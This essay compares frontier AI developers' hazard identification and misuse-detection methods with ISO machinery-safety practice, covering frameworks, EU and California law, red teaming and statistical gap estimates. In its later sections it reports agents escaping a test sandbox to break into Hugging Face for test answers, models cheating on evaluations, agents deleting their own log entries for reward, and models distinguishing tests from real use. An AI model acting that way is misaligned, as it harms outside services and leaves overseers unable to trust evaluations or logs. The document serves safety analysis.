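OpenAI's condition that a danger must be measurable differs from practice in machinery safety. ISO accepts a qualitative estimate when data are lacking, and designers do not leave out a hazard of the press because it is hard to measure. OpenAI has a practical reason for the condition, since a threshold that nobody can test for cannot trigger a safeguard. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* also introduced a separate list of "research categories" for dangers OpenAI is still trying to understand, such as a model that deliberately underperforms in tests or undermines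 its own safeguards.

Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets a "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum ability a model would need to follow one of them. This is the closest of the three methods to ISO's top-down search, although it starts only from severe harms. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that its assessments include systematic risk identification.

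### What the companies have added and dropped

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It moved nuclear and radiological threats, and most of the model autonomy category, to the research categories. It also made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category.

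Google DeepMind's 2024 framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation and extended its reviews to models that might resist shutdown, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) describes. Neither company's change followed a well-known disaster or the end of one. The companies apparently weighed similar evidence and reached opposite conclusions about persuasion.

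Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework update merged the misalignment domain with machine-learning research and added "tracked" capability levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, assesses the new levels favorably.

Anthropic has revised its list most often. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company downgraded this to a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought such abilities, at the level it had first considered, required stronger safeguards. It added a threshold for AI research at the same time. Its weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons until the rewrite of February 2026, and now cover only the first two. The current policy has no threshold for cyber operations, which earlier versions had marked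 for further investigation.

The rewrite also changed what happens at a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The company now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused and others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

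Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for automated research twice since February. The threshold is now met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In the July revision, the company clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

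A company that can revise a threshold as it approaches it gives outsiders limited assurance, but Anthropic still had to say it had reached its revised threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and the speed of its research, not on the performance of its existing models. The day before, Anthropic had said of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the threshold met, although it was uncertain.

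### Who decides

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft each Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Changing the list of hazards requires changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

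At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Accounts differ on who does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April. The paper *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

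Like frontier AI developers, press manufacturers make most of their safety decisions in-house. But a standards committee has already listed the significant hazards for their type of machine, and the law requires them to look for others, so they don't usually choose which hazards to consider.

### Separate rules for systems and models

The AI Act puts AI systems and general-purpose models on separate legal tracks, and only the one for systems uses foreseeable misuse.

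Article 9 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use, then estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from both that use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Under the final text, providers only have to address risks they can reasonably reduce, a limit like the one the French and Czech presidencies wanted.

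Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, except some open ones, to document them for the authorities and for downstream providers. The documentation covers the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of systems it can be built into, and its acceptable use policy. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must test their models, including with adversarial methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Neither article mentions reasonably foreseeable misuse.

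The model duties have applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. So no company has to assess foreseeable misuse under Article 9 until December 2027.

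The Omnibus also moved the AI rules for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer that fits a press with an AI camera will find its duties in that regulation, whose definition of misuse covers human behaviour but not interaction with other AI systems.

A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties in Article 9, much as an integrator becomes responsible for assessing a robot cell. But many ordinary uses fall under neither these duties nor those for systemic risk. When a lawyer relies on cases that a general chatbot invented, for example, the chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, and the mistake is too small to be a systemic risk.

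### The search for systemic risks under the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to find systemic risks, which Article 55 doesn't do. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. It is voluntary, but providers can follow it to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it.

Signatories must always assess four specified risks:

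- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also search for other risks. They first list risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They base this list on general research, information about their own and similar models, records of serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office. The general research can include literature reviews, incident databases, expert interviews and surveys of people affected by models, including vulnerable groups.

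The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Sources include what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and the conditions of its use, such as its tools, number of users and degree of human oversight. Finally, the signatory decides which risks are systemic and writes scenarios for each of those. The code lets the signatory choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as both are appropriate.

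This is the nearest equivalent to ISO's hazard identification in any rule for general-purpose models, and it is broader than any of the three companies' lists. A developer that surveyed teenagers and their parents might well list emotional dependence on a chatbot. But it could still exclude that risk at the last step. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Emotional dependence on a chatbot with a billion users easily meets the scale condition. However, flattery doesn't require an advanced model, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to one.

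Signatories must send the AI Office a model report that describes their search and explains their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. Those explained assumptions come close to a statement of limits. Signatories only have to publish a summary of the report, and only where publication is necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risks.

The code has led some companies to keep two lists of hazards. Its specified risks include cyberattacks and manipulation, but Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for either. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Readers now need both sets of documents to know what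 either company assesses.

### Foreseeable catastrophes in California

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of these kinds of conduct:

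- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

In machinery safety, ISO applies "foreseeable" to what people do with a machine, even if the only harm is a crushed finger. SB 53 instead applies the word to a disaster, as the AI Act does with systemic risk. A developer could therefore foresee in detail how lonely teenagers use its chatbot without having identified any catastrophic risk under the Californian definition. The definition's casualty threshold is more than 50 victims in a single incident, which the 33 lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco would not meet even if all of them concerned deaths.

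The legal lists resemble the companies' own because, according to GovAI, the developers' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The laws therefore provide little independent evidence that the companies chose the right hazards.

### Compared with the machinery steps

| Part of the machinery procedure | Current practice for frontier models |
|---|---|
| Limits of use | partial, mainly in the reports to the AI Office |
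| List of tasks | missing |
| Predictable errors of ordinary users | missing from the frameworks |
| Hazards first, severity afterwards | mostly reversed |
| Record of hazards set aside | partial |
| Residual risk | present in Anthropic's Risk Reports |

The frameworks contain more of a hazard record than their critics sometimes acknowledge. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, for example, concerns models that could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them. This threshold specifies the hazard, the people and the harm, and the Risk Reports add the existing measures and the remaining risk. The designer of the press would also record the task, the shortcut and the event that turns exposure into injury.

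The lack of a task list has the widest consequences. ISO's list of 15 tasks makes a designer consider an apprentice changing a die or an operator clearing a jam, even if neither has ever come to harm. A framework that starts with weapons and cyberattacks doesn't prompt anyone to consider a nurse checking a dose at the end of a night shift. Anthropic and OpenAI could compile a list of common tasks from their data on how people use their products, but they have not made one part of the assessment.

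Some of the missing hazards get attention elsewhere. Anthropic points to its research on suicide and self-harm, child safety, political bias and users' delusions, and to its usage policy. But studying a hazard does not necessarily oblige anyone to assess it before release, and the policy sets no threshold for any of these.

The designer of the press records the hazards set aside almost automatically, because a bruised hand stays on the list after the designer has judged it tolerable. Anthropic publishes its criteria but no list of the hazards that failed them, with a reason for each. There are signs of progress within single topics. For example, the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a separate argument that its threat modelling is sufficient and a passage on considerations outside the section's scope.

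Developers also do several things that machine builders do not. They set thresholds for capabilities that no model has yet, whereas machine builders assess the machine they are designing. They consider whether the model might tamper with the assessment. Anthropic warns that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers must carefully examine whether it has manipulated the evidence. Developers also assess malicious users far more thoroughly than ISO's draft requires.

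A less reassuring difference is that Anthropic's policy allows for comparisons with competitors. A press manufacturer could not defend an unguarded die on the grounds that rival presses cause as many injuries. Anthropic's policy provides for cases in which the risk from AI across the industry is high, but the company goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. The company must then explain the comparison and its efforts to warn the public.

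### Whether the list should be short

Anthropic defends its short list by arguing that extra attention to a few risks leads to robust safeguards, which often help with other risks too, while a much longer list would spread its staff too thin. The misalignment section of the August report is more than 60 pages long. Covering forty hazards in the same depth would take at least 2,400 pages, several times a year, which is probably more than anyone would read.

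Developers also have good reason to begin with the most severe hazards, because the harm may be impossible to undo. A company can correct a chatbot that gives bad advice on sleep after users complain, but it has to prevent an engineered pandemic the first time. Anthropic's criterion about early warning signs reflects this. A short list of hazards also makes it easier for outsiders to check whether the company did what it promised.

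The most obvious objection to the short list is that it omits cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves them out of its core threat models. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. OpenAI's experience supports his view. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, designates Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance.

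Anthropic's investigators also see a wider range of misuse than the policy covers. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the illicit copying of its models' abilities. Only biological misuse clearly matches one of the four threats in the policy. Anthropic does act on the other six, but it need not estimate in its Risk Reports how much risk remains from them.

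A list of single catastrophes also leaves out harm that accumulates across many separate incidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot with a billion users contributes to a serious injury for one user in a million each year, or 1,000 injuries a year. Suppose also that a disaster that would injure 100,000 people has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, which gives 500 expected injuries a year. Only the disaster would qualify under SB 53, although its expected injuries are half as many. Anthropic's criterion of expected damage could in principle include both. It is reasonable to give the disaster extra weight because it would be irreversible, but developers won't make the comparison if their lists leave out the individual injuries.

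Most of the disagreement is about how deeply to analyse each hazard, which is separate from whether to record it. A press designer spends a few minutes on many combinations of task and hazard, and several weeks on a handful of them. A developer could keep its four or five long analyses and add a table of everything else it considered, with a sentence on why each item needs no more work. A few people could draft such a table in weeks. The developer might worry that someone suing it could use the table to prove that it had foreseen the harm. Machine manufacturers have the same worry, but the law still requires them to keep the record.

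### Assessors inside the laboratories

Since October 2026, outside assessors have worked inside two of the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work on site within an agreed scope and under conflict-of-interest rules. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

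Two METR reviews show the change in access at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, the company shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review, the company announced that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models.

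Better access did not mean that the public saw more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the assessors could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. A table shows which kinds of important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but readers must rely on METR's account of what the missing evidence showed.

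Both of METR's reviews concern threats that Anthropic had already listed. Such reviews may miss other threats, just as an inspector who checks only the guards a manufacturer has fitted may miss an unguarded side door. In its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to judge the information, reasoning and redactions in a Risk Report and to recommend ways to reduce the risks it identifies, but doesn't specifically ask them whether a threat is missing. Reviewers may publish other concerns, so they could point out a missing threat themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request its own review, though according to thezvi it did not do so for the August report.

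## Finding misuse that the list has missed

A hazard list is a set of predictions, so it will miss some of what people do. Machine designers correct the list with experience from the factory floor. AI developers have comparable sources of information, but each covers only part of what happens.

### Accidents, near misses and talks with operators

ISO recommends that designers collect the history of accidents, incidents and malfunctions for the machine and similar ones, along with records of damage to health, for instance from noise or dust. They should also learn from people who use similar machines and, whenever practicable, talk to the future users. They have to update this information when they modify the machine.

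A near miss is an incident that could have hurt someone but didn't. If the slide of the press drops a second after the operator has pulled a hand out, the designer can learn almost as much as from an accident that crushed the operator's fingers. But near misses can easily go unreported, because nobody needs a doctor and the operator may not want to admit having reached in. Designers can find out about some of them by talking to operators. Asking how people clear a jam when they are behind schedule will probably reveal more than asking whether they follow the manual.

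ISO's warning about clean accident records also applies to records with few accidents or only mild ones. Suppose 20 presses have run for ten years (200 press-years) without an injury. If the true rate were 1.5 injuries per 100 press-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in that time. At that rate, 5,000 presses would cause an average of 75 injuries a year.

### Red teaming before release

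AI developers have four main sources of hazards that their lists have missed.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming before release | skilled testers, their time and access to the model | requests and methods that produce harmful behaviour |
| Analysis of usage logs | conversations and the recorded actions of agents | groups of similar uses, with their size |
| Developers' threat reports | accounts that investigators have caught | descriptions of how misusers worked |
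| Public incident databases | news stories and submissions from the public | records of harm or near harm |

Red teaming is the only one of the four that can find a misuse before the public has the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which covers work at Microsoft, distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks, which measure harms somebody has already defined. When a model gains a new ability, Microsoft's red team explores what people could do with it and helps define new categories of harm. For example, the team suspected that the latest models were more persuasive than earlier chatbots, so it worked out how someone might exploit this and tested a model for that misuse.

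However, many red teams also start from a list. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes how testers try to cover a model's whole "harm surface" and use taxonomies of risk to organise their attacks. It also finds that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. A team that works through a taxonomy of twelve harms may find hundreds of new ways to cause them without ever looking for harms outside the taxonomy.

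A clean test result can be strong or nearly worthless evidence, depending on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the most that one result can change a reasonable person's belief. For example, suppose a model that never does harm and one that does harm in 1% of cases each take 500 independent tests. The harmful model would pass all of them only 0.66% of the time, so the harmless one is about 150 times as likely to produce a clean result. If the harmful model instead does harm in one case in a million, it passes all 500 tests 99.95% of the time, and a clean result hardly helps to tell the two apart. It would take about three million tests for the harmless model to be even 20 times as likely to pass them all.

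Kaur checked eight evaluation suites in this way and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Cleverer attacks help only if they separate safe models from unsafe ones, since an attack that works on every model reveals little about any of them.

Red teams also typically stop once the model produces harmful content, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), so they don't learn whether a user could act on it. Reports rarely compare the result with what the same person could do using a search engine.

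The model itself can also distort the result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An operator might use a press differently when an inspector is watching, but the press itself runs the same way.

### Usage logs

After release, a provider can look for unfamiliar patterns in its logs. Reading customers' conversations one by one would be slow and intrusive. In a common privacy-preserving design, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out names, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size.

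Sampling how people use a model can reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to search for. In Anthropic's February 2026 sample, for example, automated sales outreach had grown rapidly. Most of this outreach may be ordinary selling, but an assessor could reasonably add automated spam to the list and investigate.

The minimum group size protects privacy by hiding small groups, which may include the rarest misuse. If a group needs at least 50 accounts, a new fraud involving 30 accounts will not show up. Analysts could search for it with a filter, but only if someone has already thought of it. A provider also has no logs from people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

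Another difficulty is that agents' logs may omit much of what they do. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) gave an agent a tool that ran many operations in a single script. The agent carried out 86% of its 1,283 actions through this tool, but the activity logs showed only one call per script. Methods that protect a log against tampering do not solve this, since they only prove that nobody changed the existing entries. Theodoro also cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own records, sometimes without being asked, when this raised their reward.

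### Threat reports

Threat reports describe misuse in more detail than the other sources because investigators have followed particular accounts over time. The reports can show which tasks a misuser gave to the model and which the misuser did by other means. Developers need this information for the threat profiles in NIST AI 800-1.

Anthropic's 2026 report includes the illicit copying of its models' abilities, a kind of misuse that is neither on ISO's list of foreseeable misuse nor among the four risks that the EU's code of practice specifies. According to Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Anthropic also announced in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model in an attempt to compromise American government systems.

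These reports include only misusers whom the company caught and chose to write about. If investigators are better at spotting fraud than surveillance, the reports will overstate fraud's share of misuse. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Bengio and colleagues find that harms such as AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

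### Public incident databases

Outsiders can compile an incident database without a developer's help. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the founders of the AI Incident Database modelled it on aviation because incident reporting had made flying much safer. Members of the public can submit incidents, which editors review, but most of the database's material comes from news and trade media.

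*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Neither total measures how often AI causes harm. The database and the monitor define incidents slightly differently, and the monitor also tends to pick up articles that combine several cases.

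The AI Incident Database's definition includes "near harm", so near misses qualify, but few journalists will write about a nurse who notices a chatbot's wrong dose and corrects it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that databases miss whatever the media do not report and overrepresent large English-speaking companies. A misuse common among people who use chatbots in Swahili could be absent from both databases for years.

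### Estimating the gap with capture-recapture

None of these sources shows how much misuse the list still misses, but statisticians have ways to estimate it. One is capture-recapture, a method from wildlife biology. According to a USENIX column for security specialists, it can estimate how many frogs live in a pond, and people have also used it to correct the US census for undercounting.

A biologist marks 40 frogs, releases them and later catches 50, of which 20 have marks. Since 40% of the second catch is marked, the 40 marked frogs should be about 40% of the pond, which makes 100 frogs in total. The same calculation works for hazards. As an illustration, suppose one team finds 40 hazards in an AI product, a second team finds 50, and 20 are on both lists:

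*N* = (40 × 50) / 20 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different hazards, so about 30 remain unfound. Even if every assumption holds, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 76 to 121 hazards in total, which leaves 6 to 51 still to find.

The analyst also has to decide which entries on the two lists describe the same hazard. This is harder than checking whether a frog has a mark, because "phishing emails" on one list and "impersonating a bank" on the other may or may not match. A few such decisions change the estimate considerably.

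| Hazards judged to be on both lists | Different hazards found | Estimated total | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75 | 133 | 58 |
| 20 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 25 | 65 | 80 | 15 |

A larger problem is that the method assumes the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose the product has another 200 hazards that only a nurse would recognise, and neither team includes a nurse. The teams' lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 100, although the true number is 300. Similar training also makes teams find the same hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

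Theodoro tested the method by estimating how many actions were missing from agents' logs, where the true number was known. In the main live experiment, the components that transmitted the logs failed and restarted. The estimate combined two kinds of activity log with a record of what the agents' work had changed by the end. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for integrity problems. Without the record of changes, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277, because the same failure had affected both kinds of activity log.

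The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final record. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before. A developer would therefore do better to compare two different kinds of source, such as a red team's list and users' complaints, than two similar red teams' lists.

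Comparing public incident databases would be risky for the same reason, since they rely on many of the same news stories. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) reports a more extreme case from research on aviation accidents. The project planned to use capture-recapture to estimate how many accidents it had missed, by comparing its data with two worldwide collections. It dropped the plan because its data already included both collections, so the overlap would have shown only that the project had copied them.

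Few published studies apply this kind of estimate to AI, and those that do concern related problems. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint by Hirashima that estimates how complete language models' security audits of web applications are. Another project used several models to find labelling errors, and its estimates were valid but too imprecise to improve on a simple count. No developer appears to have published such an estimate for its list of misuses.

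### Estimating the gap with Good-Turing

Capture-recapture estimates how many hazards are missing from the list, and the Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next report will concern one of them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains in an appendix that the Good-Turing estimate is the share of observations whose category has appeared exactly once.

Suppose a developer has sorted 2,000 misuse reports into categories, and 30 categories contain only one report each. The estimate is that about 1.5% of new reports (30 / 2,000) should fall outside the list. This is because each of those 30 reports would have been new to someone who had seen the other 1,999.

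The same paper gives a guarantee for the size of the error, which holds for any set of categories if the observations are independent. With *N* observations, there is a 95% chance that the error is at most

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *N*)

For 2,000 reports this comes to about 11 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true share of up to 13%. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but a developer would need more than 250,000 reports to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point.

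The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the categories. If all 2,000 reports went into ten broad groups, such as "fraud" and "harassment", probably no group would contain exactly one report and the estimate would fall to zero, even though the developer had learned nothing new about misuse. Anyone who publishes such a figure should set the categories beforehand and publish them too.

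Both methods work badly when misusers adapt. Good-Turing assumes that new reports come from the same distribution as the old ones, but a new safeguard drives some misusers to new tactics. Capture-recapture assumes a fixed set of hazards, but a new jailbreak can add to it. An estimate of 1.5% therefore describes past conditions, and a developer would have to recalculate it after every major change to the model or its safeguards. Even then, the estimate would not account for people who avoid detection, because they do not appear in the reports.

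These methods work even worse when the rarest misuse is the most harmful. In the Good-Turing estimate, an insulting poem and an attempt to build a biological weapon count as one report each. An attempt that occurs once in ten million conversations therefore adds almost nothing to the estimated share. Capture-recapture also gives each hazard the same weight, so the 30 unfound hazards could all be trivial or could include the worst one. To find rare catastrophes, a developer still has to reason from what the model can do.

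Even so, capture-recapture estimates are usually too low when the search methods are similar, so a high estimate is a good reason to keep searching if the matching is careful, while a low one is a weaker reason to stop. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing from situations that never appear in a machine-learning system's data to those that appear too rarely for the system to handle reliably. Applied to misuse, this would flag a category with three reports, which may be too few to understand how the misuse works.

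### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into outside services without any misuse by a user. OpenAI (2026) says it was internally testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and had restricted their internet access. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, to get the test answers. They also entered accounts on four other services with login details that companies had left exposed online, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026).

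A search for misuse would probably have missed this hazard if it considered only what users might do. OpenAI used the models for a test it had designed, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The threat profiles in NIST AI 800-1 would not have helped either, because each starts with a malicious person. The models took an unauthorised route to finish a task, which somewhat resembles the press operator's shortcut, but ISO's definition of misuse covers only predictable human behaviour.

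The rest of the machinery procedure would have given OpenAI a better chance. ISO's minimum list of tasks includes testing, so a press designer has to consider what happens when a technician runs the machine with a guard removed. OpenAI would likewise have had to consider what its models could reach during a test with reduced safeguards. Mylius had already used STPA to examine a similar threat, an agent that sends secret code out of an AI company.

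Testing the models' own behaviour could also have revealed the hazard. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models in cyber evaluations and that all five tried to cheat, in 8% to 14% of cases. The institute calls these rates a lower bound. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, attacked a system other than its target in about half of its cheating runs. The institute published these results in the same month as the breach, too late to serve as a warning, but OpenAI could have run similar tests itself.

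OpenAI also had near misses. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents access the internet without permission about a month before a security alert on 27 June. The alert concerned agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Warnings are easier to recognise afterwards, and it is unclear how many harmless alerts the staff were handling at the time.

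The staff's decision to continue the test is also the part of the story closest to ordinary foreseeable misuse. ISO's list includes pressure to keep a machine running in all circumstances, although Sabin doesn't say why the staff continued. An assessor who treated the people running the test as users could have listed "staff continue a test after an agent leaves its environment" as a predictable mistake, and set a rule in advance for when to stop.

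OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's investigators found a possible cause in training. According to Sabin, agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. If any of those cases came first, a shared record of near misses could have alerted the other companies.

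## Estimating the risk of each hazard

After listing the hazards, the designer of the press has to estimate how serious each one is. The estimates show which hazards need attention first, and repeating them after a design change shows whether the change reduced the risk enough.

### Severity and the three parts of probability

ISO 12100 splits the probability of harm into three elements. For an operator who clears a jam by hand, they are:

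- **Exposure:** how often the operator's hand is under the slide, and for how long.
- **Probability of the hazardous event:** how likely the slide is to drop.
- **Possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm:** whether the operator could pull the hand out in time. One example in ISO's practical guide counts this as possible if the parts move at less than 25 centimetres a second and the worker knows the danger and can react.

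Severity is hard to choose because almost any injury can be fatal. Even a cut can turn septic, but a designer who rated every sharp edge as deadly for that reason would learn nothing from the ratings. The guide suggests estimating the risk for several representative severities and using the highest result.

Harm that builds up slowly needs different treatment. The probability of hearing loss depends on the total dose of noise over years, which may come from several machines, so a machine's designer can usually supply only its noise level and leave the rest of the estimate to the employer. A chatbot's flattery may similarly do harm over hundreds of conversations that each seem harmless.

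### Two scoring tools

The practical guide contains several tools for combining the elements of risk. One adds a score for severity to a score for probability. In the guide's example, an injury scores 95 because it is very severe and 80 because it is likely. The total of 175 falls in the "high" band, which begins at 160. Totals from 120 to 159 are medium, and those from 90 to 119 are low.

Because the scores are added, a severity score of 95 puts a hazard in the low band even if its probability score is zero, whereas multiplying a severe harm by a probability of zero would give no risk at all. Adding the scores is more cautious, but it means that the total only ranks hazards and does not measure the amount of harm.

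A second, "hybrid" tool scores all four elements separately.

| Score | Severity | Exposure | Hazardous event | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scratches and bruises | not used | negligible | likely |
| 2 | needs professional treatment | less than once a year | rare | not used |
| 3 | normally irreversible, work slightly difficult | yearly to fortnightly | possible | possible |
| 4 | irreversible, work very difficult or impossible | fortnightly to daily | likely | not used |
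| 5 | not used | daily or more often | very likely | impossible |

The designer adds the last three scores to get a "class":

class = frequency of exposure + probability of the event + avoidance

A matrix then converts the severity and the class into a low, medium or high risk. Suppose the press jams once a day and the operator reaches in for a few seconds. Daily exposure scores 5, but the guide allows one point off for exposures shorter than ten minutes, so the frequency is 4. It is possible that the slide will drop (3), and it would drop too fast to avoid (5). The class is 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, and crushed fingers have a severity of 3.

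Another team might score the drop as likely and get 13. ISO expects such differences and says the benefits come from "the discipline of the process rather than the precision of the results". To score avoidance, for example, both teams have to ask whether anyone could get a hand out in time, and the answer matters more to the design than the extra point.

### A chatbot in the hybrid tool

Suppose a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day. A situation that comes up once in ten million conversations will occur 100 times a day, or about every 14 minutes. The exposure score reaches its maximum of 5 at once an hour, however long each exposure lasts, so even this rare situation scores 5. Three very different hazards might score as follows, alongside the press.

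| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Event | Avoidance | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide drops on an operator's fingers | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
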